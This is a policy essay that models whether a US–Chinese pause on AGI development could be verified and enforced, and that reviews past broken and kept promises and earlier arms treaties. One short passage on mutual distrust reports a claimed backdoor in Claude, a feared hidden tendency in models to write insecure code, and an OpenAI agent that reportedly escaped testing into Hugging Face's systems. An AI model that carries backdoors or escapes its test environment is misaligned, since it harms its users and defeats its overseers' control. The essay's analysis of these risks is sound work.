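At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so *m* must be at least 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret project. This surprisingly low standard is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a government that cheated anyway, because it was reckless or had misjudged the odds, would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Catching 90 percent of secret projects in time would require six times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for in this example.

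The threat to restart must also be believable. Here it is believable, because the honest country gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting. But if a race between both countries carried more than a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, the honest country would do better to wait and let the cheater go ahead. The cheater would know this, so no amount of inspection would deter it. The danger that gives both countries a reason to sign a treaty can also make them unwilling to enforce it.

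### Why the agreement runs out of time

Gan sets the price of monitoring at 27 × *m* for each country, where *m* is the number of findings per month. Either country can refuse the treaty and race for a payoff of 1.0, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring to get the payoff of 2.5 from cooperation. That limits monitoring to at most 0.056 findings per month. By the deterrence formula, this is enough to deter secret development only if the response window is at least 6.89 months.

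The window shrinks throughout the pause. In the example, China starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a paused leader, because 81 percent of its progress at first comes from copying American advances, and there is less to copy as it gets closer. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A secret project that starts later in the pause has more chips to begin with, so it catches up sooner.

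| Month of the pause | Months needed to catch up | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the payoff from cooperating falls below the 1.0 that each country would get by racing, and the agreement fails, even though neither country has cheated and the gap between American and Chinese models has not changed since the first day. The chip build-up that caused the failure was legal. A government that builds up chips only as a hedge shortens its rival's response window as much as one that is preparing to cheat.

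This is a serious problem for long pauses, such as the five-year one in Plan A, a proposed US–Chinese agreement. A treaty could address it by also stopping the growth of compute, or by requiring faster detection each year. The table shows only whether an agreement *could* hold. Racing remains stable throughout, so two governments that expected each other to cheat could still both cheat in the first month.

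### What moves the date

The date of 18.9 months depends heavily on the example's assumptions. Each row below changes one of them, except the row with level countries, which changes two by making the countries equal in both models and compute.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | cannot start |
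| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55 percent of control after a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | cannot start |
| Level countries, where a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

With cheap monitoring, the agreement lasts for almost all of the planned 36-month pause. A secret project started after month 31.8 would not have time to catch up before both countries were due to resume development.

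An agreement is harder to keep when the two countries are nearly equal. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, because it could do its own research instead of waiting to copy the leader's. Deterring it from secret development takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries' models were equally good, any secret advance would put the cheater in front immediately, and the incentive to cheat would depend on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months is enough, an agreement cannot start when monitoring costs as much as the baseline assumes.

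China is probably closer to this case than to Gan's main example. The example's six-month gap between the leader's and follower's models is realistic, but its follower does research only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. CSIS estimated that China had about a third as many AI chips as the United States at the end of 2025. If the follower could use about 18 percent of the leader's compute for research, it could make the agreement fail after 2.5 months, and with half of the leader's compute it could prevent an agreement from starting. A covert project could use only the chips that China managed to hide or divert, so its share may be much lower than a third. Even so, 18.9 months looks optimistic unless monitoring is cheap.

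Unequal stakes also make an agreement less stable. If the leader expects to win more than half of control in an open race, the follower gains less from cooperating and more from cheating. If the leader expects 60 percent, the agreement lasts only 2.9 months. An American negotiator who insisted on terms that reflected the American lead could therefore make China more likely to cheat.

Matched safety research works in the opposite direction. Under this term, China would do as much safety research as the United States as long as both obeyed the treaty. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 percent to 6.8 percent and raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Both countries then gain less from cheating and are willing to pay for more monitoring, so they can tolerate a window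 as short as 5.44 months, which is how the agreement gains more than six months. Inspectors would also have to check the safety research, but the term would be worthwhile even if this made monitoring up to 27 percent more expensive.

### Which numbers are assumed

Nearly all the inputs are assumptions. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Gan also chose the burden of monitoring and the game's catastrophe risks. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, supplied the six-month gap, the 12-month catch-up time and the assumption that AI would take 18 months to go from automating the engineering side of AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. Doubling that last figure moves the date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

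The value of control matters far more. If control is worth 2 instead of 4, a successful secret advance is worth 1.6, the same as cooperation, and the temptation to cheat disappears. Fearon gives a reason to prefer a lower number in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that even AGI would not let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or block every missile fired in return. A country that lost the race could still deter an invasion, so the winner would not control everything.

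The catastrophe risks are also lower than in the scenario used for the rest of the model, where a full race carries an 80 percent risk. The agreement seems to need a danger that is large but not overwhelming. If the governments believe the 80 percent figure, Gan reports, the threat to restart the race is not credible for the first six months, so the agreement cannot deter anyone. Safety research during the pause then lowers the risk enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a less dangerous scenario, where a full race carries a 28 percent risk, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

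Gan also treats the leader as having lost once a secret project passes its frozen models, but the United States might recover. In the simulation, even if China cheated from the first day and the United States waited all 36 months before restarting, American AI would still be the first to surpass human scientists in every field. Chinese cheating would therefore not be decisive if only finishing first matters. Gan models American cheating more simply, with a fixed window of 12 months. If that window shrinks as American compute grows, Washington's temptation to cheat could cause the agreement to fail at month 12.4.

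### Whether hardware guarantees would help

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building the checking into AI chips by adding a tamper-resistant processor to each one. The processor could report what the chip had computed or block forbidden work.

They argue that such guarantees would make an agreement more stable because a cheater could not get far before its rival responded. Suppose cooperation is worth 1, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0, with a 10 percent chance that a race ends in catastrophe. If the first country to cheat has a probability *p* of winning, cheating has an expected value of 1.5 × 0.9 × *p*, which is less than the value of cooperation when *p* is below 0.74. With fast detection, the other country would restart almost at once and *p* would stay near 0.5.

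This result depends heavily on how much the governments want to win. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, cheating is worthwhile once *p* passes 0.56, so detection would need to be fast. Losing to a rival is also probably better than a catastrophe, and Aarne and Petrie concede that allowing for this would make cheating somewhat more attractive. But a government that thinks the chance of catastrophe is above one third should not cheat even if it is sure to win. One third follows from their inequality, although their text says two thirds.

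Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if chips only reported forbidden work than if they blocked it. If the chips blocked it and China found a way to unlock its own, the United States might need months to unlock American chips, which would give China a long lead. If the chips only reported it, the United States could resume the forbidden work as soon as China's reports stopped or looked wrong. This would not be fast enough if a few hours of cheating were enough to win, but they consider that implausible at present.

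### What the models leave out

In all of these models, each country acts as one person with one set of preferences, but real governments contain factions. Powell describes how a shift in power between groups inside a country can lead to fighting that would not happen if each state acted as a single person. Similarly, a faction could run a covert AI project that its own leader would have forbidden. A president might prefer a payoff of 2.5 to the risk of ending up with 1.0, while a general or a company whose funding depends on the next model would lose that funding under a pause. Roussel and colleagues add that American presidents face an election every four years, which rewards decisions that bring quick benefits.

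Gan's measure of the burden of monitoring is also incomplete, because it includes the resources that inspections use but not the secrets they reveal. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so closely mixed that effective monitoring would expose both military and economic secrets. For governments that guard these secrets closely, the full burden could easily be double the figure in the example, which would prevent the agreement from starting.

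The model also leaves out a factor that could make agreements easier. Governments may value a treaty partly because it slows down their rival, apart from any gain in safety. If each government's payoff rises by 0.5 whenever the other stands still, cooperation becomes worth 3.0 and a successful secret advance 3.7, while a race is still worth 1.0. A cheater then has more to lose, because its rival resumes development if the cheating is caught. The detection rate needed to deter cheating falls from 32 to 26 percent, and the agreement can last beyond month 30. The follower might gain less than 0.5, though, since a freeze would keep it in second place.

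Misperception probably matters most. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, true or not. If China's leaders wrongly believe that an American lab is months from a decisive breakthrough, their incentives change just as much as if they were right.

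Leaders can also misjudge each other's honesty, which the 32 percent standard does not account for. Gan's deterrence formula tests whether a government gains by cheating against a rival that is certain to comply. At a detection rate of exactly 32 percent, a government is indifferent between cheating and complying, so even a slight suspicion would tip it towards cheating. Gan does not calculate the effect of suspicion, but it can be calculated from the same payoffs. If each government thinks there is a one in four chance that the other will cheat regardless, the detection rate needed rises to 36 percent. The treaty is also worth less to both governments, so they will pay for less monitoring. The agreement then fails after about three months instead of 18.9. If each thinks the other is as likely to cheat as to comply, neither has any reason to sign.

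## Why each government doubts the other's promises

A government has to guess whether its rival will cheat from what the rival is doing now and how it has treated earlier promises. American and Chinese officials often read each other's precautions as threats, and each side can list promises it believes the other broke. Most of those promises were vague and none provided for inspections, so they are an imperfect guide to how either country would treat an AGI treaty.

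### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both arm even if neither wants a fight. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and preparations for the two look the same, so that a peaceful state has no way to show it is peaceful.

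The two countries' search for security holes in each other's AI is an example of their mistrust. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that China's national database of software flaws reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's model Claude, and that the Chinese company Alibaba then banned Claude internally. American officials, meanwhile, were considering security reviews of Chinese models.

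The Chinese government would see the warning about Claude as ordinary caution, because programmers give models like Claude access to their company's code, and a backdoor could let American spies read it. It would see the American reviews as more like protectionism, because many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to inspect.

Washington would take the opposite view. A Chinese model could have a hidden tendency to write insecure code, and inspectors might not find it even with full access to the model, so Washington would consider a review a minimum precaution. It would see the warning about Claude as retaliation against an American company.

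Both governments would also have a real reason to worry, because testers who find a security flaw in a rival's model can report it or save it for an attack. As China gets better at finding flaws in Claude, American users become more exposed to attack, even if China only wants to protect Alibaba. Washington then has a reason to hire more people to probe Chinese models, which exposes Chinese users in turn.

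Suspicion can grow even when everyone reasons well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington sees a 25 percent chance that China is cheating on an AGI treaty. Satellites then find a large new data centre. China would have a 90 percent chance of building it if it were cheating and a 60 percent chance if it were honest. Washington should then raise its estimate to 33 percent. After two more such discoveries, the estimate should be 53 percent, past the point at which signing stops making sense in Gan's model. An honest China could avoid this only by not building data centres that the treaty allows.

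Accidents add to the ambiguity. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts. Recently, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and an open model from Zhipu helped to contain it. If the agent had escaped into a Chinese power company's systems instead, Beijing might have had only hours to decide whether to believe OpenAI's explanation.

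### Arms sales to Taiwan

China's oldest complaint about a broken American promise concerns Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. In a joint communiqué of 17 August 1982, the United States said it did "not seek to carry out a long-term policy of arms sales to Taiwan". It also said that the arms it sold would not exceed the quality or quantity of recent years, and that it intended to reduce the sales gradually. On the same day, President Ronald Reagan wrote an internal memo making any reduction conditional on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. The American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy there, published both documents as *U.S.-PRC Joint Communique (1982)*.

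Washington also privately assured Taiwan that it had not agreed to set a date for ending the sales, according to the American Institute in Taiwan. The US government declassified these assurances only in 2020.

The sales have continued for more than four decades. Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping may press Trump to halt Taiwan arms sales during US visit* reported that the Trump administration approved the largest package ever, worth about $11 billion, in December 2025. The United States has not done what it said it intended to do. It argues that China has not met Reagan's condition, since Chinese forces operate around Taiwan almost daily and have staged war games with live missiles. This reading has some basis in the communiqué, where the American statements follow a passage on China's policy of "striving for" peaceful reunification, but the explicit condition is in a memo that China never signed.

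Trump has since put a second arms package, worth about $14 billion, on hold and called it a "very good negotiating chip". This may please Beijing, but it worries Taiwan, because one of the 1982 assurances was that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing on arms sales to Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *MOFA mum on whether Trump arms sales remarks break Six Assurances* (2026) reports that Taiwan's foreign ministry avoided a direct answer when reporters asked whether Trump's plan to discuss the sales with Xi would break that assurance.

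In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese negotiators of an AGI treaty would have good reason to ask what private conditions the American president was attaching to it.

### The Spratly Islands

The Americans have a similar complaint about the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where China has built artificial islands on reefs that its neighbours also claim. At a White House news conference with President Barack Obama in September 2015, Xi said that "China does not intend to pursue militarization" there, according to The American Presidency Project's transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015).

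Within weeks, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman acknowledged "a limited amount of necessary military facilities for defense purposes only", as The Diplomat's *China Won't 'Militarize' the South China Sea* (2015) reported. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a CSIS project that studies satellite images, found that by 2018 military aircraft had landed on all three of China's Spratly airstrips, though at least two of those landings were to evacuate sick people. It also found jamming equipment on one of the islands. American intelligence sources told CNBC that China had placed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on all three islands in April 2018. AMTI could not tell whether the missiles stayed after military exercises ended.

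China has kept building. Later images showed that it installed six groups of antennas in 2023 and 2024, probably for jamming or surveillance. AMTI also found nine fortified positions on Mischief Reef that could hold mobile guns or rockets.

Beijing defends the weapons as legitimate. In 2016, a spokesman said that defensive facilities on Chinese territory had "nothing to do with militarization" (Beijing Review, *Deployment of Defensive Facilities on South China Sea Islands Legitimate*). In 2022, after the United States accused China of fully militarising at least three islands, another spokesman called such facilities the right of every sovereign country (The New Daily, *China asserts right to build on South China Sea islands*, 2022).

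Xi described an intention and did not define militarisation, so he could argue that he had not broken his pledge. But few people would call an island with missile shelters and jammers unmilitarised. Some Chinese analysts privately criticised Xi for making the pledge, according to Pacific Forum (2016), an American research institute, so they apparently saw it as a concession.

### Commercial hacking

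At the same press conference, Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage, and Xi confirmed the commitment. Under the agreement, both countries could still spy for national security.

This pledge has the best independent measurements. The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. *Redline Drawn* (FireEye, 2016) identified 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, including 182 into American networks. *A New Old Threat* (Segal and Laskai) reports that the monthly number fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. Reuters reported in *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) that American security executives and government advisers had concluded that China appeared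 to be keeping its word.

The 2015 pledge was probably only part of the reason Chinese hacking fell. FireEye found that the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. It suspected several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. The US Justice Department had charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, and the White House was preparing sanctions before the 2015 summit. Thirteen groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. FireEye often could not tell whether the hackers wanted commercial or military secrets, because material such as navigation software serves both purposes.

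The hacking later returned. Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* reported that Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said in November 2018 that he thought China was violating the agreement, though he added that attacks had dropped dramatically. Segal and Laskai offer two explanations. China may never have meant to stop, and may have moved the work from noisy military units to more skilled hackers in its Ministry of State Security. Or it may have cut back sincerely, then lost interest once Trump began imposing tariffs and blocking Chinese technology companies. The first would be evasion, while the second would be closer to an unannounced withdrawal.

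The evidence does not settle which is right, since detected break-ins could drop because hackers attacked less or because they hid better. The figures also cover only suspected Chinese hackers, so they cannot show whether the United States kept its side of the agreement. Beijing had already called American complaints hypocritical after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed widespread American spying in 2013.

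### The 2020 trade deal

The "Phase One" trade deal of January 2020 was much more precise. China committed to buy $502.4 billion of American goods and services over two years, $200 billion more than it would have bought at the 2017 rate. The economist Chad Bown calculated in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (2022) that it bought $288.8 billion, which was 57 percent of the commitment and less than it would have bought at the 2017 rate.

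| American exports | Share of the pledge that China bought |
|---|---|
| Farm products | 83% |
| All manufactured goods | 59% |
| Cars | 39% |
| Aircraft, engines and parts | 18% |
| Services | 52% |
| Energy | 37% |
| Total | 57% |

Beijing maintains that it honoured the deal. China's State Council Information Office blames the difficulties on the pandemic and American supply problems in its white paper *China's Position on Some Issues Concerning China-US Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). Boeing, for example, built only about 40 percent as many aircraft in 2020 as in 2019. The office also notes that China's imports from the United States grew faster than its total imports in both years.

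Some of this is fair. Bown found that travel to the United States collapsed during the pandemic, and that the American energy industry had warned the White House it could not supply what China was promising to buy. But China was behind on its purchases from the start and also missed its targets for products that were easy to ship, such as soybeans. Bown thinks signing such an unrealistic deal showed "some degree of bad faith on both sides".

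The argument continues. The United States opened an investigation into China's compliance in October 2025, almost four years after the deadline, as Bloomberg's *China warns US it will respond if trade probe spurs new tariffs* reported. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the United States had violated the spirit of the agreement by tightening export controls and restricting investment.

### The Geneva trade truce

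In Geneva in May 2025, the two governments agreed to suspend most of the tariffs they had imposed on each other that spring. China also promised to lift or pause the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken against the United States since 2 April, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025).

Within three weeks of the Geneva truce, each government had accused the other of undermining it. On 4 April China had begun to require export licences for several rare earths, metals that factories need for magnets and electronics. American officials expected China to issue the licences quickly after Geneva, but they came slowly, and on 30 May Trump declared that China had "totally violated" the agreement. China's commerce ministry replied that Washington was undermining it. The United States had warned companies worldwide against using AI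 chips from Huawei, a Chinese firm, stopped sales of chip design software to China, and announced that it would revoke Chinese students' visas.

Both accusations concern actions that the text did not clearly rule out. China's licence rule applied to every country, so Beijing could argue that it was not a countermeasure "against the United States". The Americans had made no written promise about export controls or visas. Each government had a legal case, but the other was bound to see its actions as bad faith.

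Officials repaired the truce in London that June, and the two governments later extended it. By November 2026 it was due to run until 10 January, but the new American chip limits had again led China's commerce ministry to threaten countermeasures, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted there, said officials in Beijing blamed divisions inside the US administration, which would give them reason to doubt an American promise even if they trusted Trump completely.

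### The accusation of a secret nuclear test

Among the accusations the two governments have made against each other, the closest parallel to a covert AI project is a secret nuclear test. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020 and had tried to hide the tremor. China denied this and accused the United States of looking for an excuse to resume its own tests. Trump had ordered preparations for American testing a few months before DiNanno's speech.

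The organisation that monitors the global test ban did not confirm the accusation. Its head, Robert Floyd, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small tremors that day, 12 seconds apart. The network can reliably identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These tremors were far smaller, so the organisation could not tell from the data what caused them.

The legal position is also unclear, because both countries signed the test ban treaty in 1996 but neither has ratified it, and it is not in force. A Chinese test would still have contradicted Beijing's repeated statements that it had stopped testing. The accusation is unproven on the public evidence, and China cannot easily disprove it.

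### Promises they largely kept

Some promises have held up better. In 1997 China promised to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and it largely kept its word. In return, the United States let American companies sell nuclear reactors to China, and Westinghouse later did. Each country got something it wanted and could see whether the other was keeping its promise.

In 2018 Xi promised Trump that China would control all forms of fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most American overdose deaths. China kept this promise in May 2019, and direct shipments to the United States fell sharply. But Chinese suppliers then sold the ingredients to Mexican gangs, which made the drug, and Americans continued to die from it.

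China also carried out much of the 2020 trade deal apart from the purchases. It removed barriers to American farm products and let banks such as Goldman Sachs take full ownership of their Chinese securities businesses. However, Beijing had begun lifting its limits on foreign ownership of financial firms in 2018, so the deal may have required little that it had not already planned.

China has the better record on climate promises. At the 2015 press conference, Obama welcomed China's plan for a national carbon market and recalled his own pledge of $3 billion to a United Nations climate fund. The Chinese market opened in 2021, about four years late and only for power companies. Obama paid $1 billion before leaving office, and Trump then stopped the payments. President Joe Biden later paid another $1 billion, but the United States never paid the rest.

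### The Geneva AI talks of 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. McGuire reports that the Chinese diplomats complained about export controls, and China's own summary confirms that they objected sternly to American restrictions. The two sides disagree, however, about what the complaint meant.

McGuire takes the complaint as evidence that Beijing uses safety talks to get access to American technology. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, does not mention the complaint and describes the same meeting as a "cautious but meaningful step" that covered technical risks, global governance and other shared concerns. A Chinese official might see nothing improper in the complaint, since a government that regards AI as vital to its security will treat limits on its chips as a security matter.

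Sun writes that the meeting made AI a standing item in talks between the two governments, but they did not hold another official AI dialogue for more than two years. Xiao criticises the United States for wanting to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat, and China for calling for technical talks instead of political ones without publicly setting out what it wants to discuss. The criticism of China fits McGuire's account fairly well.

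### How each side sees arms control

McGuire expects Beijing to treat any limit on its AI as arms control, which it has long distrusted. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. "Struggle" may sound more hostile in English than in Chinese, since the Communist Party uses the Chinese word, *douzheng*, for many kinds of long effort, including campaigns against poverty and pollution. Even so, strategists who hold this view would first examine an American proposal for what China would lose.

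Each government has some reason to doubt the other's promises. In early 2025 China had about 600 nuclear warheads and the United States about 3,700, according to the Swedish research institute SIPRI. China has long argued that the countries with the most weapons should reduce their arsenals first, and that openness is riskier for the weaker side, because an enemy that knows where a small arsenal is might destroy it. Inspectors of AI data centres could similarly gather information that would help their government attack them.

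American negotiators usually put verification first. Paul Nitze, who negotiated with the Soviet Union, told the Senate in 1988 that the United States should be able to detect a militarily important violation early enough to respond and deny the cheater any benefit. A country that relies on secrecy would have to give up more to meet this standard, even though it sounds neutral. American presidents have also openly withdrawn from arms treaties.

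The two sides therefore disagree about what should come first. Xiao thinks progress depends on the governments avoiding new sanctions and technology restrictions just before talks, so that some confidence can develop. McGuire thinks such restraint would set back progress, and wants to tighten export controls during the talks to keep Beijing under pressure.

McGuire also points out that China never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Nine months later, those two countries signed their first agreements on a hotline and a partial test ban. But today's American leaders did not make decisions during that crisis either, so neither government has leaders who can draw on that kind of experience when dealing with AI.

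### Would they treat an AGI treaty the same way?

Both governments seem to keep promises while it suits them, so their past breaches are a weaker warning than they would be if one government lied whenever it could. Chinese hacking fell when sanctions were close, and officials found it useful again, or less risky, when relations were already bad. American arms sales to Taiwan grew along with the Chinese forces facing the island. The political scientist Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion about threats. In the Cold War crises he studied, leaders judged an opponent's credibility much more by its current power and interests than by whether it had backed down before.

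If interests matter most in whether governments keep their promises, the temptation to break an AGI agreement could be stronger than in any case in the record, because a lead in AGI might be worth far more than a few fortified reefs or an unpaid climate pledge. But a government that seriously feared losing control of its own AGI would also have a reason to keep a treaty. Neither government had that reason in the earlier cases, since missiles on Mischief Reef and unsold soybeans posed no such danger.

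Vague wording would also make a treaty easier to reinterpret. Xi and Reagan could both reinterpret their statements because "militarization" and "gradually" have no fixed meaning. A cap of 100 units of compute would be more precise, like the trade deal, where anyone could calculate the shortfall. But it would be harder to verify, because customs officers record soybeans as they arrive and nobody keeps a similar record of secret training runs. The hacking pledge had a similar problem, since even specialists could not tell whether hacking had declined or was better hidden.

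The two countries also tend to disappoint each other in different ways. Private conditions and changes of president have weakened American promises, so Beijing might worry most that a future president will reinterpret or leave an AGI treaty. Chinese promises have been weakened by narrow definitions and hard-to-trace activity, so Washington might worry most about loopholes and secret projects. This pattern is based on only a handful of cases, and the American measures after the Geneva truce show that Washington uses loopholes too.

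These cases also overrepresent broken promises, because governments and newspapers remember the arguments over them and soon forget the promises that were kept. But several of the kept promises required little sacrifice, so they do not show that either country would give up something as valuable as a lead in AGI.

Each government's record may affect whether the two sign a treaty more than whether they keep it. An American president who accepts McGuire's judgement that China is "unlikely to abide" by an AI agreement has little reason to offer one, and a Chinese leader who considers the American record on Taiwan has little reason to accept. But McGuire also believes that Beijing would be far more likely to comply if it feared detection and reprisal, so he expects its behaviour to depend more on the chance of getting caught than on its history.

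## How earlier arms treaties were kept, evaded or abandoned

The United States and China have never signed a two-party treaty to limit their weapons, so the closest precedents for an AGI treaty come from other rivalries. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit their battleships. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons while secretly expanding its own programme. In 1987 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles while inspectors watched. These governments generally put their own security first, which sometimes meant keeping the treaty.

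### The Washington naval treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were racing to build battleships that none of them could comfortably afford. In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they stop building and scrap many of their ships. Three months later the three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy that capped each navy's total tonnage of aircraft carriers and of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

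| | Capital ships allowed (tons) | Carriers allowed (tons) | Capital ships given up (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 771,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 591,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 415,000 |

The last column comes from Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) and includes unfinished ships. No capital ship could weigh more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions nobody could start building a new one for ten years. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to add fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Each country had to tell the others the size and building dates of its new capital ships and carriers, but nobody had the right to inspect the ships.

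Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly for its own security. According to Costlow's *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (2022), Japanese admirals considered 70 percent of American strength "absolutely mandatory" but agreed to 60 percent because they knew Japan would lose an unrestricted building race. The treaty kept Japan behind, but it also limited how much a rival with far more industry could build. China could accept a cap on AI for the same reason if its leaders thought the American lead would otherwise grow.

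The limits on battleships worked well at first. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, found that the navies scrapped ships exactly as the treaty directed and that governments cut their naval budgets.

### Ships that exploited or exceeded the limits

The treaty allowed any number of smaller warships, as long as none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns above 8 inches. The navies therefore competed over cruisers, and Japan intended its heavy cruisers to replace the battleships it could not build. This was legal, although Hughes had promised that the treaty would end the naval race.

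The definition of an aircraft carrier covered only ships of more than 10,000 tons, so a navy could build smaller carriers without using up any of its allowance. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed this loophole by counting carriers of any size, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

Some ships broke the limits. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, report that the American carriers Lexington and Saratoga weighed close to 36,000 tons, though the treaty allowed at most 33,000. The United States could cite a clause permitting 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack, but that clause applied to rebuilding existing ships, and these two were new conversions. Japan's cruiser Atago and Italy's Gorizia were each about a fifth heavier than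 announced.

Downs and colleagues also list Japan's battleship Yamato, which weighed almost twice what Japan had announced. However, Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired, so the deception did not breach the treaty.

Japan used its Mogami-class cruisers both to cheat on treaty limits and to hedge against the limits ending. It reported their weight as 8,500 tons, but they weighed about 11,000. Each ship carried 15 guns, which were small enough for it to count as a light cruiser under the 1930 treaty. From 1939, after the limits had lapsed, Japan replaced these with ten 8-inch guns per ship, which turned the ships into heavy cruisers.

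The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, according to the political scientist Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite. Foreign observers could count Japanese cruisers in harbour but could not easily tell whether a ship weighed 10,000 tons or 12,000. When American officials knew of or suspected a violation, domestic politics discouraged them from doing much about it.

### Japan's withdrawal

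The 1930 treaty gave Japan almost 70 percent of American strength in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers. Many Japanese naval officers were furious. An assassin shot the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, six weeks after he won final approval for the treaty. Opponents of naval limits gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts, and by 1934 Japan was demanding a fleet as large as the American or British one.

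Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito told the Americans that Japan objected to the unequal ratios but did not intend to expand its navy. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Hull (1934), the US secretary of state, accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. He also pointed out that the limits would stay in force until the end of 1936, because the treaty required two years' notice.

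The United States expanded its navy slowly during those two years. President Franklin Roosevelt had already persuaded Congress to approve more than 100 ships over eight years, but in 1936 the navy still did not plan to reach the strength the treaty allowed until 1942. Costlow, who works at a think tank sceptical of arms control, partly blames the treaties, because Congress did not want to pay for ships that the next conference might abolish. Henry Stimson, who negotiated the 1930 treaty for the United States, blamed Congress and the president instead.

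Stimson has the better argument about the limits themselves, because a cap cannot hold back a country that has not reached it. But Costlow is probably right that the hope of further agreements made it easier to delay.

The slow start was dangerous. In September 1941 a Japanese government document warned that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, and that Japan might then have to surrender without a fight. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor three months later. Powell's model of war predicts this kind of attack by a country that expects to become weaker. The country with less compute could be similarly tempted to attack if an AI treaty ended and its rival began to build faster.

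### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain proposed an international ban, and in April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. But according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme a few months earlier, at the end of 1971.

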